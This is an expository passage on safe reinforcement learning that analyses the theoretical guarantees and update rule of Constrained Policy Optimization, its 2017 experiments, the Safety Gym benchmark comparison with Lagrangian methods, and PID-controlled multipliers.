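Trust region methods limit the change in a policy by its KL divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions:

D_KL(s) = Σₐ π′(a|s) log(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)).

Pinsker's inequality says that D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2) in every state. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. Writing D̄ for the average KL divergence over the states that π visits, the average of D_TV is therefore at most √(D̄/2). If D̄ is 0.01, this comes to 0.07, or seven percentage points of action probability. (The courier's update would never qualify under such a limit, since KL divergence is infinite when the new policy takes an action that the old one never takes.)

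Achiam and colleagues first derive a strict update. It requires

surrogate cost of π′ + β√D̄ ≤ d, with β = √2·γε/(1 − γ)²,

and it subtracts a similar penalty from the reward surrogate that it maximizes. The left side is an upper bound on the true expected cost, so any policy that meets this condition is feasible. If the current policy is feasible, it meets the condition itself, with no divergence and no change in cost, so the update always has a solution. A learner that starts from a feasible policy thus stays feasible at every update, and its expected reward never falls.

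Using a fixed coefficient allows only very small steps. Because ε depends on the candidate, a fixed coefficient has to cover the worst case. Achiam therefore substitutes the largest advantage of any action in any state, which does not shrink as the candidate approaches the current policy. Suppose that advantage is 1, γ is 0.995, the cost limit is 10 and the current policy has an expected cost of 8. Then β is about 56,000, and a candidate that leaves the surrogate cost at 8 qualifies only if D̄ is below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. For small updates, step length is proportional to √D̄, so these steps are about 2,800 times shorter than those allowed by D̄ ≤ 0.01.

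CPO therefore drops the penalties and uses a trust region, a set of policies close enough to the current one for the surrogates to be useful. Its update is to

maximize the reward surrogate, subject to surrogate cost ≤ d and D̄ ≤ δ,

where δ is a number that the designer chooses. Schulman and colleagues' trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, has the same form without the cost constraint. The new bound gives guarantees for both.

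Proposition 1 bounds how much expected reward a TRPO update can lose. TRPO can always keep the current policy, which has a surrogate gain of zero, so the policy it chooses has a surrogate gain of at least zero. The true expected reward can fall by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now computed from reward advantages. The same guarantee holds for CPO if the current policy is feasible. If the current policy exceeds the cost limit, CPO cannot keep it, and the update may have to reduce the reward to bring the cost down.

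Proposition 2 covers the cost:

J^C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)².

Here π_new is the policy after the update, d is the cost limit, δ is the largest average KL divergence allowed per update, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of π_new's average cost advantage relative to the policy it replaces. The second term follows from Corollary 2 with √(δ/2) in place of the average of D_TV. This term does not accumulate across updates, because each update starts from the current policy's actual cost and requires the surrogate to be at most d. The possible losses of reward in Proposition 1, however, can add up.

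### The size of the guarantee

In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues set γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01. The extra term in Proposition 2 is then

√0.02 × 0.995 × ε / 0.005² ≈ 5,600 ε.

If the cost of each step is 0 or 1, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 200, whatever the agent does. With d = 10, the limit in two of the paper's tasks, the proposition's bound of 10 + 5,600ε is below this maximum only if ε is below about 0.034.

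That condition is hard to meet. Suppose that in a single state the new policy moves 5% of its probability from one action to another that leads, on average, to one more unsafe step in the future. Then ε is at least 0.05 and the permitted excess is at least 280, which is more than the highest possible cost. This is true even if the agent never visits that state. Limiting the average KL divergence does not prevent this, because the policy can change completely in a rarely visited state while barely affecting the average.

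Scaling down every change in action probability reduces both ε and the average divergence, so the error term falls in proportion to the square of the change. Cutting the excess from 280 to 1 would require changes about 17 times smaller.

The discount factor matters more than any other setting. In the table, δ stays at 0.01 and the cost limit is 5% of the highest possible cost, as in the example above.

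| γ | Permitted excess over the limit | Highest possible cost | Largest ε for an informative bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 ε | 10 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 ε | 100 | 0.068 |
| 0.995 | 5,600 ε | 200 | 0.034 |
| 0.999 | 141,000 ε | 1,000 | 0.0067 |

Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, observe that trust region methods perform best with γ close to 1, where the existing bounds do not justify them. Proposition 2 is unlikely to explain any practical success of CPO. It shows that the excess is finite and that smaller updates reduce it, but at the settings people use, it rarely gives a figure a safety engineer could rely on.

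### What "near-constraint satisfaction" means

The abstract of the CPO paper claims "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". This describes Proposition 2, and "near" refers to the extra term. The related-work section makes the stronger claim that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", which is true of the strict update but not of the trust-region update that CPO is based on. The paper does, however, present CPO as a practical approximation to the guaranteed update. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), keeps the weaker wording in its abstract.

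Even the weaker guarantee assumes that the learner knows the current policy's expected cost J^C(π), its advantages and the average KL divergence without error, and that it solves the update exactly. No learner fully meets these conditions, and CPO estimates the quantities from sampled episodes and a trained critic, then solves a simplified version of the update. An error in J^C(π) carries over in full, so if the estimate is 3 too low, the new policy's cost can be 3 higher than the bound permits. The proof also covers only finite sets of states and actions, as Achiam and colleagues acknowledge, but their robots have continuous ones.

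Achiam had worked out the effect of one of these errors in 2016. If the estimated advantages are wrong by up to c in each state, the bound remains valid with an additional term of 2c·E[D_TV]/(1 − γ), which CPO's propositions omit. With γ = 0.995, δ = 0.01 and c = 1, the term can raise the bound on cost by as much as 28, nearly three times a limit of 10. But a learner cannot observe c, and the corrected bound still requires exact averages over states and actions.

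### Later bounds

Metelli and colleagues remove some of the looseness by replacing ε with half the difference between the largest and smallest average advantages across states. The two state distributions each add up to 1, so raising the advantage by the same amount in every state doesn't change the error, and only the spread matters. For the courier, the averages are 0.09 on the sidewalk and 0.9 in the road, so 0.405 replaces 0.9. The bound on the candidate's cost drops from 17.1 to 8.2, which is below the maximum of 10. The bound doesn't improve when the largest and smallest average advantages are equal in size and opposite in sign.

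Dai and Gluzman replace one of the bound's two factors of 1/(1 − γ) with an ergodicity coefficient, which measures how long a difference in the starting state continues to affect where the agent is. If this effect fades quickly, the coefficient stays small even as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In the courier example, the coefficient is 5.3, while the factor it replaces is 10. At γ = 0.995, the coefficient would be 9.6 and the original factor 200. They prove that no smaller constant works in a bound of this form. The result helps explain why large discount factors can work, but a model-free learner can't calculate the coefficient because it doesn't have the transition probabilities under the new policy.

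*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) avoids state distributions by treating expected cost as a function of the policy's parameters and bounding the error of a linear approximation to it. The new policy's cost is at most the limit plus ½εδ̂, where δ̂ sets the size of the update and ε is now the largest second derivative of the cost along the step. This bound no longer contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², but ε is unknown and is not guaranteed to be small in a long episode.

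The problem is worse for language models. A model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each token is an action, and training usually applies no discount. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the original bound is infinite when γ = 1. Its replacement uses the length of the response in place of 1/(1 − γ), and a version based on the average divergence is tighter for long responses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that for 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 in a reward that cannot exceed 1. If the divergence over the whole response is only 0.01, their own bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 with more information about the change in the policy, but both figures are still above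 1. Their bounds also grow more slowly with length, and at a divergence of one millionth per token the best of them is at most 0.35, while the classical bound is still about 17.

Work on constrained learning still uses the 2017 form of the bound. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability of a high total cost, and their theorem includes CPO's bound on the average cost unchanged. They note that the bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to match, and that their theorem, like the original, leaves out estimation error.

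## The CPO update and its first experiments, 2017

CPO's update maximizes the reward surrogate subject to the cost limit d and the trust-region limit δ. Solving this problem exactly for a neural network would take too long, so Achiam and colleagues solve a simpler problem that approximates it near the current policy, then check the answer against the sampled data before adopting it.

### From episodes to a small problem

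In each iteration, the learner samples a batch of episodes from the current policy and uses them to estimate four quantities. The excess c = J^C(π) − d is the measured cost minus the limit, so it is negative when the cost is below the limit. The vectors g and b are the gradients of the surrogate reward and the surrogate cost, with one entry for each network parameter. The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the average KL divergence.

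Let x be the change in the parameters. If x is small, the reward surrogate changes by about g·x and the surrogate cost by about b·x. The KL divergence needs a second-order approximation. It is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so its slope at x = 0 is also zero, and the first term that matters is ½xᵀHx. The problem becomes

maximize g·x, subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The trust region is now an ellipsoid centered on the current parameters. It extends farther in directions that affect the policy's behavior less. The cost limit is a flat boundary that either cuts through the ellipsoid or misses it. Methods published in 2026 still use this approximation. For instance, *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves the same local problem with an added term for extreme costs.

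### Solving for the step

The problem has thousands of unknowns, one for each parameter, but its dual has only two: a multiplier λ for the cost limit and a second one, κ, for the trust region. (The CPO paper calls them ν and λ.) Once both are known, the best step is

x = (1/κ) H⁻¹(g − λb).

The vector g − λb is the gradient of reward minus λ times cost, as in the learned-penalty methods. H⁻¹ corrects for the shape of the trust region, and κ sets the length of the step.

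With a single cost limit, both multipliers can be computed with a formula from q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. A step in the trust region can change the estimated cost by at most √(2δs), so comparing c with this number shows whether the limit matters.

If c is below −√(2δs), no permitted step can reach the limit. CPO then sets λ to zero and takes the same step as TRPO. If c lies between −√(2δs) and √(2δs), the boundary cuts through the trust region. The TRPO step may still satisfy the limit, in which case CPO takes it. Otherwise the best step ends exactly on the boundary, and the multipliers are

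κ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) ) and λ = (r + κc)/s.

If c is above √(2δs), no step in the trust region brings the cost down to the limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the recovery step,

x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b,

which reduces the estimated cost as much as the trust region allows.

For example, take a policy with two parameters, with H the identity matrix, δ = 0.5, g = (1, 1) and b = (1, 0). The trust region is then a circle of radius 1, and only the first parameter affects the cost. Here q = 2, r = 1 and s = 1, so one step can change the cost by at most 1.

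| Excess c before the step | Multiplier λ | Step x | Change in reward surrogate | Excess after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | +1.41 | −0.49 |
| −0.2 | 0.80 | (0.20, 0.98) | +1.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | (−0.50, 0.87) | +0.37 | 0 |
| 1.5 | recovery | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 |

In the second row the policy is below the limit, but the TRPO step would exceed it, so CPO uses up the remaining allowance of 0.2 and takes the rest of the step in the second parameter. In the third row the policy is over the limit, but one step can correct this and still raise the reward a little. In the last row even the recovery step leaves an excess of 0.5, so the next policy is infeasible too.

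As c rises toward 1, the multiplier grows without bound. At c = 0.99, the multiplier is 8.0 and the step is (−0.99, 0.14), almost the same as the recovery step. Achiam and colleagues justify the recovery step by noting that the ordinary step approaches the same direction as the feasible part of the trust region shrinks to nothing.

When the policy is exactly at the cost limit, c is zero and λ = r/s. If H is also the identity, λ = (g·b)/(b·b), which is the multiplier in Uchibe and Doya's projection. But CPO also applies the limit before the policy reaches it.

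CPO also computes λ from scratch at each update, whereas a learned multiplier depends on past violations. Suppose a primal-dual learner reaches c = 0.5 in this example with λ still at zero. It takes the step (0.71, 0.71), which raises the excess to 1.21. With a learning rate of 0.01, its multiplier then rises by 0.005. CPO would have used a multiplier of 1.58 for that same step.

### Conjugate gradients

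In practice H is too large to invert. The humanoid's policy in the 2017 experiments has about 9,000 parameters, so its H has about 81 million entries. But the formulas use only the vectors H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, which CPO, like TRPO, approximates by conjugate gradients. This method solves equations such as Hx = g using only products of H with vectors, without forming H itself. The learner can compute each product by differentiating the KL divergence, taking the dot product with the vector, and differentiating again.

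The method starts at x = 0 and first moves along the remaining error, g − Hx, as far as is useful. Each later direction combines the new error with the previous direction so that the new move does not undo earlier progress. Suppose H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the policy is more sensitive to the first parameter, and let g = (1, 1). The first move reaches (0.4, 0.4), leaving an error of (−0.6, 0.6). The second move goes along (−0.24, 0.96) and reaches the exact solution, (0.25, 1). With thousands of parameters, an exact answer could take thousands of moves, so implementations stop after a fixed number and return an approximation.

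Schulman and colleagues, in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), describe the whole procedure as needing only slightly more computation than the gradient alone. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) is less favorable, pointing out that every iteration needs products with H and extra evaluations of the policy, and that the computation grows with the network, the batch and the number of iterations. The networks of 2015 were small (the one for Atari games had 33,500 parameters), which may explain part of the difference. CPO has to run conjugate gradients twice per update, once for g and once for b.

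Enforcing the trust region helped in the TRPO experiments. Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with the natural gradient, which moves in the same direction, H⁻¹g, but uses a fixed coefficient instead of recomputing κ at each update. Even with the best of several coefficients, the natural gradient never produced a walking or hopping gait that moved forward, while TRPO learned both gaits.

### Checking the step

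The linear and quadratic approximations may be inaccurate at the far end of the step. CPO therefore recomputes the reward surrogate, the surrogate cost and the KL divergence for the proposed policy, using the same sampled data but no approximation in x. If the proposal fails a test, CPO shortens the step and tries again, a procedure called a backtracking line search.

Suppose the surrogate cost in the second row of the table actually changes by x₁ + x₁², where x₁ is the change in the first parameter. The proposed step of 0.2 then raises it by 0.24, which exceeds the allowance. If CPO shortens the step to 80% of its length, x₁ is 0.16 and the surrogate cost rises by 0.186, which is within the allowance.

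OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning methods, uses this factor of 0.8 and makes up to 20 attempts. If none passes, the policy stays unchanged and the learner samples a new batch. When the policy's cost is below the limit, a step passes if the surrogate reward does not fall, the surrogate cost rises by no more than the remaining allowance, and the KL divergence is at most δ. When the policy's cost is above the limit, the surrogate reward may fall, but the surrogate cost must not rise.

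The pseudocode in the CPO paper is stricter, since its line search accepts only steps that satisfy the limit itself. Taken literally, this rule would always reject the recovery step, and it would reject nearly every shortened step that starts above the limit. In the third row of the table, for example, 80% of the step removes only 0.4 of the 0.5 excess.

The line search catches errors in the linear and quadratic approximations but not errors in the surrogates themselves, so a step can pass every test and still exceed the cost limit when the agent runs the new policy. CPO's step enforces the limit at most on the estimated surrogate cost, and not during recovery, so *CSPO* (2026) overstates the guarantee when it describes the step as enforcing feasibility at each iteration.

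The estimates c and b must also be in the same units, although multiplying every reward by ten leaves the step unchanged because λ and κ both grow tenfold. In OmniSafe's code, c is an excess in total cost per episode, while b is the gradient of an average cost advantage per step, without the surrogate's factor of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this makes the limit appear about 100 times further away than it is. The boundary would then rarely appear to cross the trust region, and the program would mostly alternate between TRPO steps and recovery steps. Results for CPO can therefore depend on the implementation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured than a common method with a learned multiplier, but more complex to implement.

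### Cost shaping with a failure predictor

Achiam and colleagues expected errors from sampling and approximation, on top of the excess that their worst-case bound permits. To leave a margin, they constrain a larger cost in place of the true one:

C⁺ = C + Δ, with Δ ≥ 0.

Because Δ is never negative, a policy whose expected shaped cost C⁺ is within the limit also has a true expected cost within the limit.

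In the experiments, Δ is the estimated probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next T steps, multiplied by a weight. A neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units estimates this probability from the current state. The learner updates the network at every iteration, usually with 25 steps of gradient descent. The horizon T is 5 steps for the point robot and 20 for the others.

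The margin can be large. Suppose the ant robot crosses into the unsafe region for a single step, and the predictor gives this a probability of 1 at each of the 20 steps before. The crossing has a true cost of 1 but a shaped cost of about 21, more than twice the limit of 10 in that task. In one of the five tasks the weight on Δ is 0.01, so a perfectly predicted accident has a shaped cost of only 1.2. Shaping also helps with learning, because it spreads a rare cost over the steps that lead to it.

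CPO with cost shaping is model-free in the sense that it does not estimate the system's dynamics, although the CPO paper calls its predictor a "learned model". The predictor takes in a state and returns the chance of trouble under the current policy. It does not predict which state an action leads to, so the learner cannot use it to plan, and its estimates go out of date when the policy changes. In these respects it resembles a critic, which is standard in model-free learning. Schulman and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast TRPO with earlier work that explicitly estimated the system's dynamics. The basic CPO algorithm does not need this predictor.

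### Two tasks and three robots

In the Circle task, a robot earns reward for running around a large circle but must stay in a narrow strip through the middle of it. The reward is its speed around the center times its distance from the center, divided by one plus its distance from the circle. The cost is 1 for each step outside the strip. No wall marks the edge of the strip, so the robot can detect it only through the cost. For the point robot, the strip is 5 units wide and the circle's radius is 15. For the ant, a four-legged robot, the strip is 6 units wide and the radius is 10. Running around the whole circle at constant speed would put the point robot outside the strip 89% of the time and the ant 81% of the time.

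In the Gather task, the robot earns 10 points for each green apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb. The point robot starts each episode with two apples and eight bombs on the map, and the ant with eight of each. The ant also loses 10 points if it falls over, which ends the episode. The simulated humanoid was used only in the Circle task.

| Task | Maximum episode length | Steps sampled per update | Cost limit | Training runs |
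|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 10 |

Each training run used a different random seed. The batches are large, which matters because CPO relies on an accurate estimate of c. In Point-Gather, one update uses more than 3,000 episodes. If the number of bombs per episode follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.1, the standard error of the estimated cost is about 0.005, or 5% of the limit. In Ant-Gather an update may use as few as 200 episodes, and the same calculation gives a standard error of 16% of the limit.

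### What the experiments found

CPO kept the cost near the limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly at the limit in the two point-robot tasks. TRPO, which ignores the cost, exceeded the limit in every task, confirming that the best unconstrained behavior broke the limits. The paper presents these results as learning curves averaged over runs, with no table of final rewards and costs, so we cannot tell how often individual runs exceeded the limit.

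Most of these curves show the shaped cost, except those for Point-Gather, where episodes were so short that the experiment did not use shaping. Showing the shaped cost is conservative for CPO, since the true cost is never higher. It is less fair to the competing methods, because when their curves rise above the limit, part of the rise is predicted danger, and the true cost may have stayed within the limit.

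Achiam and colleagues plot the true cost in a separate test with the ant, where they trained CPO with and without shaping. Shaping brought the true cost closer to satisfying the constraint and almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. They describe CPO without shaping as "nearly constraint-satisfying". Shaping was therefore useful but not the main reason for the results, at least in Ant-Circle and Ant-Gather. They report no such comparison for the humanoid, which has the largest network and the fewest episodes from which to estimate its cost, about 50 full-length episodes per update.

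### A sensitive setting in the cost estimates

For the ant and the humanoid, the results depended on how the learner estimated cost advantages. At each step, the critic's error is cₜ + γV^C(sₜ₊₁) − V^C(sₜ), where V^C is now the critic's estimate. Generalized advantage estimation adds up these errors from the present step onward, weighting the error k steps later by (γw)ᵏ, where w is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.995 and w = 1, an error 20 steps later has a weight of 0.90. With w = 0.92 the weight is 0.17, and with w = 0.5 it is less than a millionth. The higher w is, the more the estimate depends on the costs observed in the rest of the episode, which are noisy, and the less it depends on the critic.

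With w = 1, the learner substantially overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues chose w = 0.5 for the larger robots and found that 0.92 worked nearly as well. The point robot did equally well with any value of w.

The two-parameter example shows that overestimating the gradient b does the most harm when the policy is already infeasible. Suppose c is 0.5 and the learner estimates b as (2, 0) when it is really (1, 0). By its estimate, changing the first parameter by −0.25 is enough to reach the limit, but this removes only half of the excess. At c = 1.5, the same error makes the limit appear to be within reach, so CPO takes a mixed step that leaves an excess of 0.75, whereas the recovery step would have left 0.5. Below the limit, the overestimate makes CPO too cautious.

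### Comparison with fixed and learned penalties

Achiam and colleagues also trained agents using TRPO with a fixed penalty of 1, 5 or 50 on the shaped cost. (The 2017 paper prints this penalty with a plus sign, which Achiam's thesis corrects to a minus.) In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 led to high reward and very large costs. With a penalty of 5, the agent avoided costs but never learned to earn reward. If a suitable fixed penalty exists for this task, it lies between 1 and 5, and a designer would have to find it by repeated training. CPO does not need this search because it calculates a new multiplier at every update.

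A learned multiplier also avoids the search, which makes it the more important comparison. The baseline, primal-dual optimization (PDO), used the same networks, trust region and line search as CPO, and differed only in how it set λ. It usually ended with a feasible policy but did not stay feasible during training. In Ant-Circle, its cost was close to the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose sharply, faster than the multiplier could adjust.

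A multiplier that adapts slowly does have this weakness, but the experiment does not show how much a better setting would reduce it. Achiam and colleagues tried two learning rates, 0.001 and 0.01, and report results for 0.01, which did better. They used it in every task, although the cost limits differ by a factor of 100. In Point-Gather, an agent that collects one bomb per episode exceeds the limit by 0.9, which raises the multiplier by only 0.009 per update. After 100 updates, the penalty for a bomb would still be below 1, while the reward for an apple is 10.

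They also started the multiplier at 1,000 in the two point-robot tasks, reasoning that it could fall later if it was too high. The agent then satisfied the limit but sometimes earned much less reward. At a learning rate of 0.01, however, the multiplier could barely fall, so this was in effect another test of a fixed penalty, at a very large value. Even an agent with zero cost lowers the multiplier by only 0.05 per update in Point-Circle and 0.001 in Point-Gather, so after a thousand updates it would still be at least 950 in the first task and 999 in the second.

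The 2017 paper concludes that CPO generally enforces constraints better than PDO without reducing reward. Achiam's 2021 thesis repeats this conclusion but limits it to "these experiments", and adds that the comparison with multiplier methods is "complicated and merits further analysis".

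## Safety Gym and the return of the multiplier, 2019 to 2022

The evidence that CPO outperformed learned multipliers came from five tasks and a baseline tried with only two learning rates. Two years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei repeated the comparison in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a much larger set of tasks that the paper introduced, called Safety Gym. This time the learned multipliers kept close to the cost limit and CPO did not. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes the outcome as "overturning a previous result in the field".

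### Eighteen tasks

Safety Gym puts a simulated robot in an arena with things to avoid. The robot is either Point, which can turn and drive forward or backward on a plane, Car, which has two wheels with separate motors, or Doggo, which has four legs and twelve controls. Each robot has three tasks: reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of places. Each combination of robot and task comes in two levels of clutter, which makes 18 constrained tasks. Nine more tasks have no clutter, so researchers can check whether an agent can do the task at all.

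Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can cross but should avoid. Among the solid obstacles, vases move when the robot touches them, pillars are fixed, and "gremlins" travel around the arena. In the button tasks, pressing the wrong button is also unsafe. In the Circle tasks of 2017 the unsafe region was always in the same place, but here the layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorize a safe route and has to react to what its simulated range sensor detects.

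The cost is 1 at every step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit d on the expected undiscounted cost of an episode at 25, so a feasible policy is unsafe on at most 2.5% of steps on average.

### Counting the harm done in training

Ray and colleagues track the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost since training began divided by the total number of steps. The cost rate is meant to capture harm done during training, which the final policy's cost leaves out. A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average cost per training episode equaled the limit.

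Ray and colleagues admit that their choice of cost rate as a measure of safety during training is open to dispute. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened, and the measure allows comparisons between training runs of somewhat different lengths. It also counts every unit of cost, whether or not the policy is over the limit, on the grounds that equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. But a very long run can dilute a bad start, and a run that swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a run that has a cost of 50 per episode in the first half and 0 in the second has a rate of 0.025, the same as a run that stays at 25 throughout. Adding up only the excess over the limit, as Stooke and colleagues did a year later, distinguishes the two runs.

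No on-policy learner can bring the cost rate close to zero, because it has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Ray and colleagues therefore expected more from methods with a memory or a model of the environment. Some later benchmarks exclude the training period from their main results. *CRAX* (2026) keeps the cost limit of 25 but reports the reward and cost of the final policy, averaged over 128 evaluation episodes.

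### The 2019 results

The comparison covers five algorithms: TRPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO), TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. TRPO and PPO ignore the cost. PPO is a simpler relative of TRPO that limits each update by clipping the ratio of new to old action probabilities. The Lagrangian versions add a learned multiplier λ, in practice by replacing the reward advantage A with A − λA^C. This requires only a small change to existing code, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives as one reason for PPO-Lagrangian's popularity.

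Costs and returns differ greatly between tasks, so Ray and colleagues divide each agent's return and cost rate by those of unconstrained PPO, and its excess cost over the limit by PPO's excess. With a limit of 25, if PPO has a cost of 105 in some task, its excess is 80, and an agent with a cost of 45 has a scaled violation of 20/80 = 0.25. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks at the end of training, with three random seeds for each task.

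| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

In the task where PPO has a cost of 105, CPO's violation would correspond to a cost of about 72, nearly three times the limit, and TRPO-Lagrangian's to about 26. A method whose average cost is exactly at the limit would still have a violation score slightly above zero, because episodes or seeds below the limit do not offset those above it.

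CPO achieved more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but it did so by exceeding the cost limit. Unconstrained TRPO achieved a still higher return and exceeded the limit by more. The benchmark ranks any agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that satisfies it, regardless of return.

Results varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian achieved 56.5% of PPO's return at a violation of 0.014. With Doggo it achieved 5.4%, and PPO-Lagrangian achieved none. Both stayed near the limit with Doggo mainly because they failed to learn the task, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk well. CPO's violation with Doggo was 1.065, against 1.513 for unconstrained TRPO, the method it extends, so the constraint reduced the cost but left it far above the limit. Ray and colleagues conclude that safe locomotion needed new algorithms.

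### Why CPO fell behind

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to enforce the limit to approximation errors, and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They note that the Lagrangian methods enforced the limit "despite approximation errors".

A plausible explanation for this difference is that CPO calculates λ from scratch at each update. This gave CPO the speed that made it attractive in 2017, but it also means that a repeated error never accumulates into a stronger penalty. Suppose that at every update the true cost ends up 2 higher than CPO predicts, because the new policy reaches states that the surrogate does not account for. An update meant to bring the cost to the limit therefore leaves it 2 above. The next update corrects for this excess, but the same error leaves the cost 2 too high again. A learned multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above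 the limit, whatever the reason.

Ray and colleagues blame CPO's approximation errors, but their experiment did not isolate that cause, and several other things had changed. They left out the failure predictor, which was meant to compensate for those errors and in 2017 had made up for almost all of them with the ant. The comparison was still fair, since the Lagrangian methods had no predictor either, but it did not test the full 2017 method.

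CPO also had fewer episodes per update than in 2017. A batch of 30,000 steps contains 30 episodes for Point and Car, and Doggo's batches contain 60. In 2017, each batch contained at least 200 episodes for the ant and hundreds or thousands for the point robot. If the standard deviation of the episode cost is 25, the measured excess over the limit has a standard error of 4.6 with 30 episodes, almost a fifth of the limit itself. A slowly changing multiplier averages this noise over many updates, whereas CPO responds fully to each estimate.

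A third possible cause is the setting w, which controls how far ahead the cost-advantage estimates extend. In the 2017 experiments, CPO took unsafe steps at w = 1 and did well at 0.5 and 0.92. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) lists 0.97 as the default for cost in the code that OpenAI released with Safety Gym. If the benchmark runs used that default, their w was closer to 1 than any setting known to work for the larger robots.

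Finally, Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that their results do not show the best that each could do. The 2017 comparison had a similar problem, but there the multiplier was the method that was barely tuned. Neither study shows which approach is better when both are well tuned.

The finding about CPO has held up better than the one about the Lagrangian methods. *SteinGate* (2026) compared them on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 suite with similar robots and obstacles. CPO earned relatively high returns at costs near or above the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian also stayed above the limit for long periods. Whether a learned multiplier enforces the limit depends on the task and on how the multiplier changes during training.

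### The multiplier as a controller

Achiam then worked with Stooke and Abbeel to address the multiplier method's overshoot and oscillation during training, which they observed in most Safety Gym tasks. The ordinary update is a form of integral control because it adds up past violations. Stooke and colleagues point out that such a controller, when badly tuned, typically produces a quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier.

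Their analysis extends the one by Platt and Barr from 1988. Write g = J^C − d for the excess and x for the policy's parameters, and treat training as continuous in time. The policy moves at the rate ∇J − λ∇g, where ∇ denotes a gradient, and the multiplier moves at the rate αg. Differentiating the first equation once more and substituting the second gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = −∇²J + λ∇²g.

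Each dot denotes a rate of change during training, and ∇² a matrix of second derivatives. The equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring, where the last term pulls the policy toward the limit and A acts as friction. If A is small, the policy overshoots, and if A is negative in some direction, the swings in that direction can grow.

Now let the multiplier also respond to the present excess, so that its rate of change is αg + βġ. Since ġ = ∇g·ẋ, the friction becomes

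A + β∇g∇gᵀ.

The added matrix can never be negative. It resists movement that changes the cost and leaves all other movement alone.

For the courier, who takes the fast route with probability p, A is zero, so all the friction comes from the new term. The equation becomes

p̈ + 9βṗ + 9α(p − 1/3) = 0.

Any positive β makes p settle at 1/3, the best feasible policy. At β = (2/3)√α, p settles there as fast as possible without overshooting.

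### The full update

A PID controller, a standard tool of industrial control, combines three responses to an error: one proportional to its present size, one to its integral over time, and one to its derivative. After each batch, the method of Stooke and colleagues measures J^C and computes

Δ = J^C − d,

I ← max(0, I + Δ),

∂ = max(0, J^C − previous J^C),

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update. The integral term is necessary because, when the cost is at the limit, Δ is zero and only the accumulated I can hold λ at the value that keeps the policy there.

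The derivative term can act before a violation. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 12 to 15, and I is zero. The ordinary multiplier stays at zero until the cost passes 25. With K_P = 0.1 and K_D = 0.5, the proportional term is −1 and the derivative term is +1.5, so λ is already 0.5. Because of the maximum in ∂, the derivative term resists increases in cost but never slows a decrease. In theory, it is less clearly stabilizing than the proportional term because it also weakens the existing friction, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

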